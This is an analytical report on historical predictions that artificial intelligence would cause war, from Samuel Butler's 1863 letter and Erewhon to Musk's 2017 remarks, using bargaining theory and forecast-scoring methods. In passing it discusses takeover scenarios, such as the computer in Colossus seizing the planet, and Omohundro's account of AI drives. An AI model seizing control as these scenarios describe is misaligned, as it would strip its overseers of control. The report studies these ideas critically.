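# Early predictions that artificial intelligence would lead to war, and how they have fared

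## What was predicted, and the ideas needed to follow it

For more than 150 years people have said that thinking machines would bring war. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the idea in 1863, some eighty years before the first electronic computers. In 2017 public figures such as Elon Musk of Tesla were raising it about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once needed human thought. The people who raised it in between differed on who would fight, what the fight would be about and whether anybody could prevent it, so each claim needs to be judged separately.

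Governments now discuss some of these fears. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons have come up at the United Nations, at US-China summits and in the US Congress. It also links the fear to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' decision to move its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. The article itself argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

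### Four kinds of prediction

The predictions fall into four kinds.

- People fight the machines. Butler's essay of 1863, the first entry in the online timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, calls for "war to the death" against every machine.
- A machine's mistake starts a war between people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and a number of critics in the 1980s feared this. In 1983, as the World Economic Forum (2018) recounts, a Soviet warning computer misread sunlight on cloud tops as an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the man watching the screen, reported a false alarm to the duty officer.
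- Nations fight for supremacy in AI. Musk called the race for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- People fight each other over a ban. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, forecast a war between those who want to build godlike machines and those who would stop them.

D. F. Jones combined two of these in his novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes control of the planet.

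In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. This includes civil wars and guerrilla campaigns but excludes a single act of sabotage. A missile launch on a false alarm fits the definition badly, at least until the other side retaliates.

### War over AI and war with AI

A war over AI is caused at least partly by the building or control of AI. In a war with AI, armies use AI as a tool, as they might use radar, but the war has other causes. Most of the predictions concern war over AI, so the use of AI on a battlefield does little to confirm them.

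To tell the two apart, the political scientist Karl Mueller asks whether the AI race would produce hostilities between countries that would not otherwise occur, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He considers the most relevant route to be preventive attack, in which a state uses force to halt or slow a rival's real or imagined progress toward more advanced AI. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines or researchers. Mueller notes that these targets could also be attacked for other reasons. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might strike the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions, but Taiwan would still be the cause of the war.

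Some preventive attacks, such as cyberattacks and sabotage, could stay secret, so the absence of a known attack is weaker evidence than the absence of an open war. A war that began with a computer's false alarm would partly fit both categories, because the computer would be a tool, but the war would not have happened without its error.

### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. In 1966, for example, C. Maxwell Cade wrote that handing government to machines "will eventually lead to the domination of the whole Earth" by a single central authority. A scenario, such as *Colossus*, describes what could happen. A warning is a claim about what will happen unless people act. Butler expected machines to hold "the real supremacy over the world" in time, and he proposed destroying them all to prevent it.

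Forecasts, scenarios and warnings have to be judged differently against later events. A forecast is wrong if the predicted event doesn't happen, but a scenario isn't, because its author claimed only that the event was possible. A warning that people heeded looks at first like a failed forecast, because the event it warned of didn't happen.

Famous remarks about AI are often hard to classify as predictions of war. The World Economic Forum quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever wins the race for AI superiority "will become the ruler of the world". That remark does not mention war. Musk ranked possible causes of a world war but did not say how likely one was.

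This history includes satire and novels because they often made the arguments before the serious books did, or at the same time. The Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy humanity, dates from 1921. The novel *Colossus* appeared in the same year as Cade's book, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the two as making the same argument about rival nations and superior machines. Its compiler included fiction only if it added an idea. He left out *The Terminator* (1984), which a reader had proposed, because he could think of nothing new in it.

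This report counts a novel as a scenario, because a novelist does not assert that the plot will come true. A novel shows when an idea was in circulation, but its author gets neither credit nor blame for what happened afterwards. Satire needs more care, since a satirist may mean the danger seriously and the remedy as a joke, or the reverse.

### Superintelligence

Many of the predictions depend on superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, which does not yet exist. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's definition of an older term, "ultraintelligent machine": a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better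 one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, a small lead in AI might suddenly become an enormous one, and much of the fear of war between nations rests on that possibility.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed another chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that anyone can define superintelligence usefully. He writes that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is "more of a placeholder than a definition". Once people imagine any power that the laws of physics permit, they can imagine endless threats and no defence. He prefers to ask what such a machine could not do. If a general chooses the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in a private room, no intelligence can work out the answer before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. Superintelligence could still be dangerous, but a prediction of war that relies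 on the word alone does not explain how greater intelligence would lead to victory.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Political scientists have a standard way of thinking about that step, called the bargaining account of war. Fearon (1995) set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in the form that most later work uses. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so.

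In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100 and can either agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each party $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so it is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each of them. Any split that gives both parties more than $30 is therefore better for both than war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range, and in whole dollars they give each party between $31 and $69.

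In the general version, the thing in dispute is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of a on A and b on B, whoever wins. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the total losses from fighting, so a deal is possible as long as war causes some loss. This holds even when one side is much stronger, because relative strength shifts the range but doesn't close it.

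Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The range for A's share then runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein uses the same model, but his text misprints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), which in this example would reduce the range to a single point, 0.4.

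Fearon needed three assumptions: that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and that the sides can divide the thing in dispute. Under these assumptions, war between rational states needs a special explanation, and he found two good ones.

#### Poor information

If each party in the $100 example is certain it would win, each values war at $100 minus the $20 cost of fighting, or $80. No split of $100 gives both of them $80, so they fight. They would also fight if each put its own chance of winning at 75%, because each would want at least $55, and the two demands add up to $110. At 65%, each wants at least $45, and a deal is possible. The threshold is 70%, where the two sides' combined overoptimism is worth $40, exactly what peace would save them.

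Two sides can't avoid a war simply by telling each other how strong they are, because each gains by bluffing and so neither can believe the other. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought little of the Japanese forces, and Japan could not correct them. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it just said it was strong, and a convincing account of how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

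Goldstein thinks this failure is especially likely in a conflict between people and AI systems, because the odds of victory cannot be worked out from test scores, the two sides have never fought before, and people who assume that machines will always be docile put their own chance of winning at 100%. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps applies similar reasoning to states. A government can count a rival's missiles, but progress in AI lies in code and data that outsiders cannot easily inspect. She concludes that a fast and visible advance toward human-level AI might be safer than a slow one that is hard to observe. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety.

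#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell uses the 1930s to show that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation for war. Britain made concessions at first, when it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As it became surer of his aims, it became more willing to fight, so better information brought war closer. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

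A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one side cannot trust the other to keep the deal later. The most important case is a shift in power, which Goldstein describes with two rounds of bargaining. As an illustration, suppose there is $100 to divide in each round, war costs each side $20, and the winner of a war in the first round takes the money in both. Side B has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but side A is growing stronger, and by the second round B's chance will have fallen to 20%.

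If B attacks at once, it can expect 80% of $200, less $20, which is $140. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the full $100 in the first round. A has no reason to give it anything in the second round, because B could gain nothing by fighting then (20% of $100, less $20, is zero). Peace is worth at most $100 to B, so B attacks.

Yet both sides would do better than war by dividing the $200 so that B got $150 and A got $50. War leaves A with an expected $20. To carry out this deal, A would have to pay B at least $50 in the second round, when B could no longer force it to. A may sincerely promise to pay, but with no court or police to enforce the promise, B cannot rely on it.

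Neither side in this example is mistaken about the odds in either round, and B does not expect A to invade. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Whether they fight depends on the size of the shift. If B's chance of winning fell only to 70%, fighting in the second round would still be worth $50 to it, A would have to offer at least that much, and the two could keep the peace. Across several kinds of commitment problem, Powell likewise finds that the danger comes from shifts of power that are both large and fast.

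This is why Good's intelligence explosion matters to the theory of war. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large or sudden jumps in the power of AI systems: steady gains from more data and computing power, abilities that appear abruptly as systems grow, and AI that improves AI. The same reasoning applies to a country whose rival is about to acquire such systems. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues makes the main objection. A state with nuclear weapons can still destroy its enemy's cities, whatever software the enemy has, so its bargaining power would not collapse as B's does in the example. Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so they may strike if they think a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation, even if engineers know that belief is wrong.

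#### Where the account fits badly

The bargaining account fits predictions of a race between nations well, but it fits predictions of a war between people and machines only if the two sides are roughly equal in strength. Goldstein himself excludes machines so strong that the conflict would be like a person stepping on an anthill.

Two sides fighting over whether to ban godlike machines may find it hard to divide what they are fighting about, because there is little middle ground between building such a machine and not building it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about periods of very rapid AI progress, suggests that such progress might create new issues that allow no compromise. Powell argues that even when the sides can't divide what they are fighting about, a bargain both prefer to fighting exists in principle, and the obstacle is again that neither can commit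 to honouring it.

War by machine error is the hardest to fit into Fearon's account, since a false alarm has nothing to do with the terms of a deal. His closest example is two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would like best to shoot the other in the back. A commander whose screen shows incoming missiles is in that position, and also believes the other side has already fired. Fearon doubts that the advantage of shooting first has often caused wars by itself, and Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Neither point settles what would happen if a commander had nuclear missiles and only a few minutes to decide. The essay on AI takeoff adds that people who face a fast and unfamiliar situation may make large errors while acting in ways that look reasonable.

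### The cases by date

- 1863 and 1872: Samuel Butler on a war against the machines.
- 1960 and the 1980s: Norbert Wiener, and later the critics of computerised defence, on war by machine error.
- 1966 and 1983: C. Maxwell Cade, and then the authors who wrote about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, on national supremacy through machines.
- 1989 to 2008: Hugo de Garis on a war over whether to build superior machines.
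- 1993 and 2000: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist, on whether a ban could hold.
- 2017: Putin, Musk and others on rivalry between states.

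## How an old forecast is judged

Few of the people who predicted wars over machines gave a date or a probability, and most were not writing for readers who might check their predictions. Judging all these predictions by the same standard takes six steps.

1. Recover the exact words and their date.
2. Split the text into single claims.
3. Fix the resolution criteria, meaning the stated facts that would settle whether a claim came true, without using hindsight.
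4. Decide whether the claim is due.
5. Compare it with a base rate, meaning how often events of its kind have happened in the past.
6. Give a verdict on a five-point scale.

### The exact words and their date

Famous forecasts tend to lose their context as people repeat them. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work that a man can do, and writers often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, notes that in the original passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage over machines in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

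Some quotations may be false. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine, for example, is too unreliable to count as evidence for or against anybody. It quoted another AI pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It also reported that other researchers agreed such a machine could "wipe out war and poverty", which would be a notable forecast of peace through AI. The reporter got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky denied having said what the article attributed to him, and another researcher complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

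Dates matter because forecasters change their minds. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century, and by 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. Each forecast has its own deadline and needs to be judged separately. Arb, a research consultancy that scored hundreds of old predictions by science-fiction writers, used separate columns for the author's exact words, the year of the prediction and the year it was about.

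### Splitting a text into claims

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count a statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false. That includes conditional statements and claims that something is impossible. When a claim is not testable as written, they look for the most reasonable version that is. They warn against exaggerating the claims of authors one dislikes and understating those of authors one admires.

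Some forecasts leave very little to test. Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His argument still allows for a program that beats every human in any situation a human would ever meet, so it rules out very little about the future of AI.

An invented sentence shows how the splitting works: "Before long, thinking machines will drag the great powers into war." It contains four claims.

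- Machines that can think will exist.
- At least two great powers will fight each other.
- The machines will be a cause of that war.
- All of this will happen "before long".

The sentence is true only if all four claims are true, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the machines will exist, a 20% chance of war if they do, and a 25% chance that they will be a cause of any such war. The combined chance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4%, before accounting for the date. Judging the claims separately also means that an author who was right about the machines gets no credit for predicting a war that didn't happen.

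### Resolution criteria

A good criterion would let a person who could see the future answer the forecast question without asking what it means. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues call this the clairvoyance test in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). For the forecasts they collected in 1988 and 1997, the question was whether each country on a list would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, would count as a nuclear power under some definitions but not this one, because it has never declared them.

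A judge of the invented sentence would need a list of the countries that count as "great powers". Goldstein's definition of "war" would do, and the judge could decide whether the AI race was "a cause" by asking Mueller's question, whether the hostilities would have occurred without it.

Without criteria like these, judges disagree. Volunteers who rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 split over one about cochlear implants, which give deaf people some hearing. "True" was the most common rating, but many chose "weakly false" or "false". *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a forum post about this and similar exercises, attributes the split mainly to loose wording, since raters differed widely over what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

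Hindsight can also mislead a judge at this step, because knowing how things turned out may make an old text seem clearer, or sillier, than it was. Armstrong and colleagues advise judges to ignore later events and assess the claim on what people knew at the time. They also suggest imagining that somebody else wrote it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, so that the author's reputation doesn't affect the reading. Gavin Leech, who worked on Arb's scoring, often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name.

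Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording as a common obstacle to judging old forecasts. It adds that even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the evidence is secret, untrustworthy or missing. A war between great powers would be hard to miss, but evidence of why governments started it might stay in closed archives for decades.

### Whether a claim is due

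A dated claim can be judged once its date has passed. Good's three deadlines have all passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so those claims failed. A conditional forecast, of the form "if A, then B", can be judged only after A has occurred.

An undated forecast can only be proved right, because its author can always ask for more time. Sometimes, though, the text implies a deadline. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and he died in 2016, before any machine had done so. But the word "may" makes this a scenario, so it did not fail. In 1967 he went further and wrote that he was "convinced" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is about 30 years, that forecast failed in the late 1990s.

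If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't come, the outcome alone cannot show whether they prevented it or it was never going to happen. Anyone judging the warning therefore has to ask what its author thought would prevent the disaster, and whether people did it in time.

Some authors rule out this defence themselves. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so he could not later explain the absence of those famines by saying that people had listened. Dan Luu recounts in *futurist predictions* that Ehrlich changed "1970s" in the opening of his book to "1970s and 1980s". A judge should hold him to the original date and treat the revised one as a new forecast.

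### Base rates and the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probability was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a war does not happen, a 90% forecast of it scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, and a 10% forecast scores 0.01. If the war does happen, the two scores are reversed. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

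Few early writers on machines and war gave probabilities, so the Brier score seldom applies to them directly. It still helps explain why a forecast has to beat a base rate. Anyone can get a good average score by predicting each year that the next will bring no great war, because most years bring none.

Even a long series of scores is hard to interpret because great wars are rare. Suppose one war breaks out in 20 years. A forecaster who said 0% every year gets 19 scores of 0 and one of 1, which average 0.05. A forecaster who said 10% every year gets 19 scores of 0.01 and one of 0.81, which also average 0.05. The first forecaster does as well as the second despite having thought the war impossible, and would have had a perfect record if the war had not come.

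The base rate of world wars is uncertain. The 20th century had two, which suggests a risk of very roughly 2% a year, but two events are a tiny sample. At 2% a year, the chance of no world war between 1945 and 2026 is 0.98 to the power of 81, or about 19%. At 1% a year it is about 44%. The absence of a third world war is compatible with either figure, so it does not refute a 1945 estimate of 2% a year.

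The length of the period matters as much as the yearly risk. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. People mistakenly add the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%. A forecast of war "within a hundred years" is therefore much less bold than a forecast of war next year.

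Nobody has fought a war over AI, so there is no base rate for one. The best available benchmark is the rate for all great wars, which is too high because only some of them would be about AI. An extrapolation from the deaths in past wars, such as de Garis's, relies on a trend rather than a base rate and assumes that the trend will continue.

### The verdict scale

Every claim in the six cases gets one of five verdicts.

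| Verdict | When a claim gets it |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The event happened as the author described it, by the deadline if there was one. |
| Partly fulfilled | A substantial part of the event happened, or all of it happened late. |
| Failed | The deadline passed, or the stated condition came about, and the event did not follow. |
| Not yet due | The deadline is still ahead, or the stated condition has not come about but still could. |
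| Untestable | No event could count against the claim, or nobody can get the evidence needed to settle it. |

If a forecast gives no date and the event has not happened, the forecast is untestable unless the text implies a deadline. A warning is also untestable if people took the action its author called for.

Most disputes are about near misses. If someone predicted in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010, and it happened in 2011, the prediction was strictly wrong. *dan luu on futurist predictions* points out that this is a very different error from predicting the event for 1965 when it still hasn't happened. The label "partly fulfilled" distinguishes the first kind of error from the second.

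The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accounts for lateness by comparing the pace of events with the pace in a scenario. It graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, this way in February 2026 and updated the grades in July. For example, if a scenario has some measure of AI ability rising by 40 points in a year and it actually rises by 20, events are moving at half the scenario's pace. This works for things that grow gradually but less well for war, because events could keep pace with a scenario for years without the war it predicts ever happening.

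### Forecasts of when machines would match people

Most predictions of war over AI combine a forecast about technology with one about politics. Researchers have studied the technology forecasts more, and forecasts of when AI would arrive have done badly.

In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Oscar Firschein and colleagues reported in 1973 that 27% of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. More than half expected such computers by about 2022. Muehlhauser notes that nobody seems to have asked the scientists how confident they were, and he knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

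Those percentages are about timing and give no probability of war. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that an expert group studying the Air Force's future research needs did not expect machines alone to be able to do much thinking "of military significance" before 1980. That forecast is about machines as a tool of war and does not imply that they would cause one.

Armstrong and colleagues used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. The dates showed no sign of converging. For dates up to 2100, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One reason for this poor record is that people who predict AI get almost none of the quick feedback that helps experts improve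 their judgement. A forecast of war that depends on when AI arrives is therefore uncertain too.

The same researchers examined five famous cases in detail and found that experts' predictions were not always reliable. In 1955 four scientists, including Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College. They thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this estimate would have seemed the most reliable one at the time, but was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who worked outside the field, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the day would fade.

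Verdicts on forecasts can go out of date too. Armstrong and colleagues gave Dreyfus credit for claiming that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. That was reasonable in 2014, but chatbots now routinely handle ambiguous sentences, so a judge today would give him less credit.

The fifth case they examined was Steve Omohundro's paper on the "drives" that advanced AI systems would have. They found it much better as a warning of what such systems could do than as a statement of what they would necessarily do. An argument that AI will lead to war can likewise be a good warning but a poor forecast.

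### Lists of future inventions

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 for "Not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence was among the worst.

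Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. If that means they gave each forecast a 90% chance, each of the 45 hits scores 0.01 and each of the 55 misses scores 0.81, for an average Brier score of 0.45. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser thinks this reading is probably right, because Kahn and Wiener described a separate list of "less likely" innovations as roughly even bets. But he points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for judging how hard the forecasts were.

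Kahn and Wiener cautioned in the book that planners could not usefully look nearly as far ahead in international relations, including war, as in fields such as city planning, because sequences of unique events are harder to project than long-term trends.

Arb's project covered the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky explains that he chose them because they were famous for their stories, so their fame didn't depend on having predicted well. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and rated each prediction for correctness and for difficulty, from already generally known to "prescient, no trend to go off". Of the predictions Karnofsky looked at, which reached at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got about half right, Clarke did about as well, though his correct predictions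 were less impressive, and Heinlein got about 35% right.

Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine" overall. He noted that Heinlein had predicted that war would not end, and guessed that many people at the time would have disagreed. But there is almost always a war somewhere in the world, so a correct forecast that war will continue is only weak evidence of Heinlein's skill.

Luu takes a much less favourable view. He counts near misses as misses, while Karnofsky left them out of his percentages, and this lowers all three writers' scores. He also disputes some items that Arb scored as clearly right, including a passage about computers in professional sport that was mostly questions. In his own study, he took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their predictions strictly. None of the futurists he could score did better than 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku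 got 3%.

An accuracy percentage means little unless the scorer says what counted as a hit, and Kurzweil's predictions are the clearest example. Peter Diamandis, an admirer, credited him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found 4 correct predictions out of the 59 he could rate, or 7%. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess an earlier set of his predictions, and called the results surprisingly good but his self-assessment very inaccurate. A later exercise covered 105 predictions for 2019. According to *dan luu on futurist predictions*, 3 of these count as true if the average rating must be below 1.5 on a scale where 1 means "true", and 14 if "true" only has to be the most common rating.

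A perfect score may also mean little. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, but Luu notes that Caplan mostly bets against people who have made extreme claims, a method that will not predict any big change until it is already very likely.

Selective quotation does even more to make forecasters look accurate. Luu points out that someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right is 4% accurate, but quoting only the 20 can make them look like a prophet. The inventor Buckminster Fuller once described in an interview an accounting system in which wealth was really energy and could only increase. His admirers cite this as a prediction of Bitcoin, which does not come close to fitting the description.

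The six cases from Butler to Musk are also a selected sample. People remember them partly because later events made them seem relevant, and the sample leaves out forgotten writers who expected machines to bring peace or change nothing. We therefore cannot use the share of fulfilled claims to judge how accurate early predictions about machines and war were in general.

### Forecasts about world politics

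Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, used to be very doubtful about long-range political forecasts. In a passage that Luu quotes, he wrote that, apart from lucky hits, there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts.

A later study by Tetlock and colleagues gave forecasters a better chance. They took forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and scored them after the last ones came due in 2022. The forecasts covered which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run, both of which change slowly. Specialists in each subject did better than educated generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

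*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the scores as AUC values. For the nuclear forecasts, the AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that later acquired nuclear weapons than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, and even the 5-year forecasts scored only 0.86.

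These scores are impressive for forecasts made 25 years ahead, but they don't show that anyone can predict a great war. Some questions were easy, since anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. AUC also measures only how well a forecaster ranks the countries, so one who gave every country far too high a probability could still score well. Tetlock and colleagues add that their samples were small and that the forecasters had little time to think.

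The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if events that nearly happened, or that people feared, had occurred. When they assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the specialists' advantage grew. When they assumed a nuclear war, the advantage disappeared. A single rare event can change who looks like a good forecaster. In 1997 the researchers had also asked for the probability of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, periods that end in 2047 and 2097.

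## Samuel Butler's war on the machines, 1863 and 1872

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote "Darwin among the Machines", a letter that the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed on 13 June 1863. He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony, and in the letter, signed "Cellarius", he applied the idea of evolution to machinery. Nine years later he built three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* around the same idea. In the novel, a country bans modern machinery and then fights a civil war over the ban.

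### The argument of 1863

The letter, as it stands in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914), goes through six steps.

1. Machines develop faster than living things. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and found the progress of animals and plants slow beside it.
2. People do for machines what natural selection does for animals. They keep and improve the useful designs and drop the rest, so that watches might one day make clocks extinct.
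3. Machines increasingly run themselves. Butler thought this "self-regulating, self-acting power" would serve them as intellect had served people.
4. People tend the machines. More and more workers look after them, and more and more inventors spend their lives improving them.
5. People and machines come to depend on each other.
6. Supremacy passes to the machines. Butler called this "simply a question of time" and gave no date.

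Butler's argument is weakest where it infers the machines' supremacy from people's dependence on them. He wrote that if mankind died out, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse. If each side needs the other, dependence alone doesn't show which of them rules.

The supremacy Butler predicted was mild, which summaries of the letter often leave out. People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them to feed and repair them and to build new ones. The machines also could not eat people the way people eat sheep.

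Butler nevertheless called for "war to the death", with every machine destroyed. If this was impossible, he wrote, "the mischief is already done" and people are already slaves, content with their bondage. He thus treated the main objection to his plan as proof of servitude. His argument works only if being unable to give something up is the same as being ruled by it. People could not give up growing crops either, but that doesn't mean crops rule them.

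The war he proposed would also have been one-sided, because the machines of 1863 could not fight. The machines' owners could have fought, as they do in the novel.

### The ban in *Erewhon*

The narrator of *Erewhon* (Butler, 1872) crosses a mountain range and finds a country with a ruined railway station, a museum of old machines and hunters who use crossbows. Its engineering had once been far ahead of Victorian England's. Then a professor wrote a book that convinced the country that machines would supplant the human race. This happened about 400 years before the narrator's visit according to one chapter and 500 according to another, and Butler admitted in a preface that the novel had inconsistencies.

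The professor fears how quickly machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He compares their progress in the last thousand years with the twenty million years for which, he supposes, conscious beings have existed. He also answers objections that the 1863 letter had passed over. One is that machines will always be servants, and he replies that a servant can become a master too gradually for anyone to notice. Another is that machines can't reproduce. He replies that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system, so people may be part of the reproductive system of machines.

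He also explains why people don't stop improving machines. Anyone who fails to adopt better ones "is left behind in the race of competition", so each person has a reason to keep improving them, whatever the result for everybody. Stopping would also cause hardship. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, and suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without adding any food. The professor wants to act anyway because every delay will make the task harder, which is how the declining side reasons in a commitment problem.

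Some of the professor's opponents expect no fight. They think the change will be too gradual for people ever to feel insulted by it, and that most will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. His only reply is that he shrinks from the idea with horror.

The country destroyed all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years and outlawed further invention. The law treated offenders as if they had typhus, a very serious crime in a country that punishes illness. The professor had asked for a cutoff of 300 years, would have preferred 500, and had warned that less than 300 would not be enough. The 271-year limit followed several years of argument over a type of mangle, a laundry machine popular with washerwomen. The authorities finally ruled the mangle dangerous and set the limit just high enough to ban it.

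The ban therefore came before the civil war and was achieved by persuasion. The war began when a reaction against the ban nearly succeeded. Butler calls the two sides machinists and anti-machinists, and the division is much like the one Hugo de Garis forecast more than a century later. The fighting lasted many years and reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists won and wiped out every trace of opposition.

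On the advice of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, the anti-machinists in *Erewhon* used every known improvement in weapons during the war and invented several more. Butler presents this as a joke, but people who give up a technology before their enemies do may indeed be unable to make their enemies give it up. After winning, the anti-machinists wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books. By the time the narrator arrives, scholars have been collecting the fragments for about two hundred years, with no more thought of using them than an English antiquary has of using flint arrowheads.

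### Did Butler mean it?

In a letter to Darwin dated 11 May 1872, about six weeks after *Erewhon* appeared, Butler called the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was "Butler's analogy", meaning *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, who argued that God had made both nature and the divine government described in the Bible because the two are alike. The argument about machines also relies on likenesses, such as the suggestion that an engine may be alive because it eats coal and breathes air.

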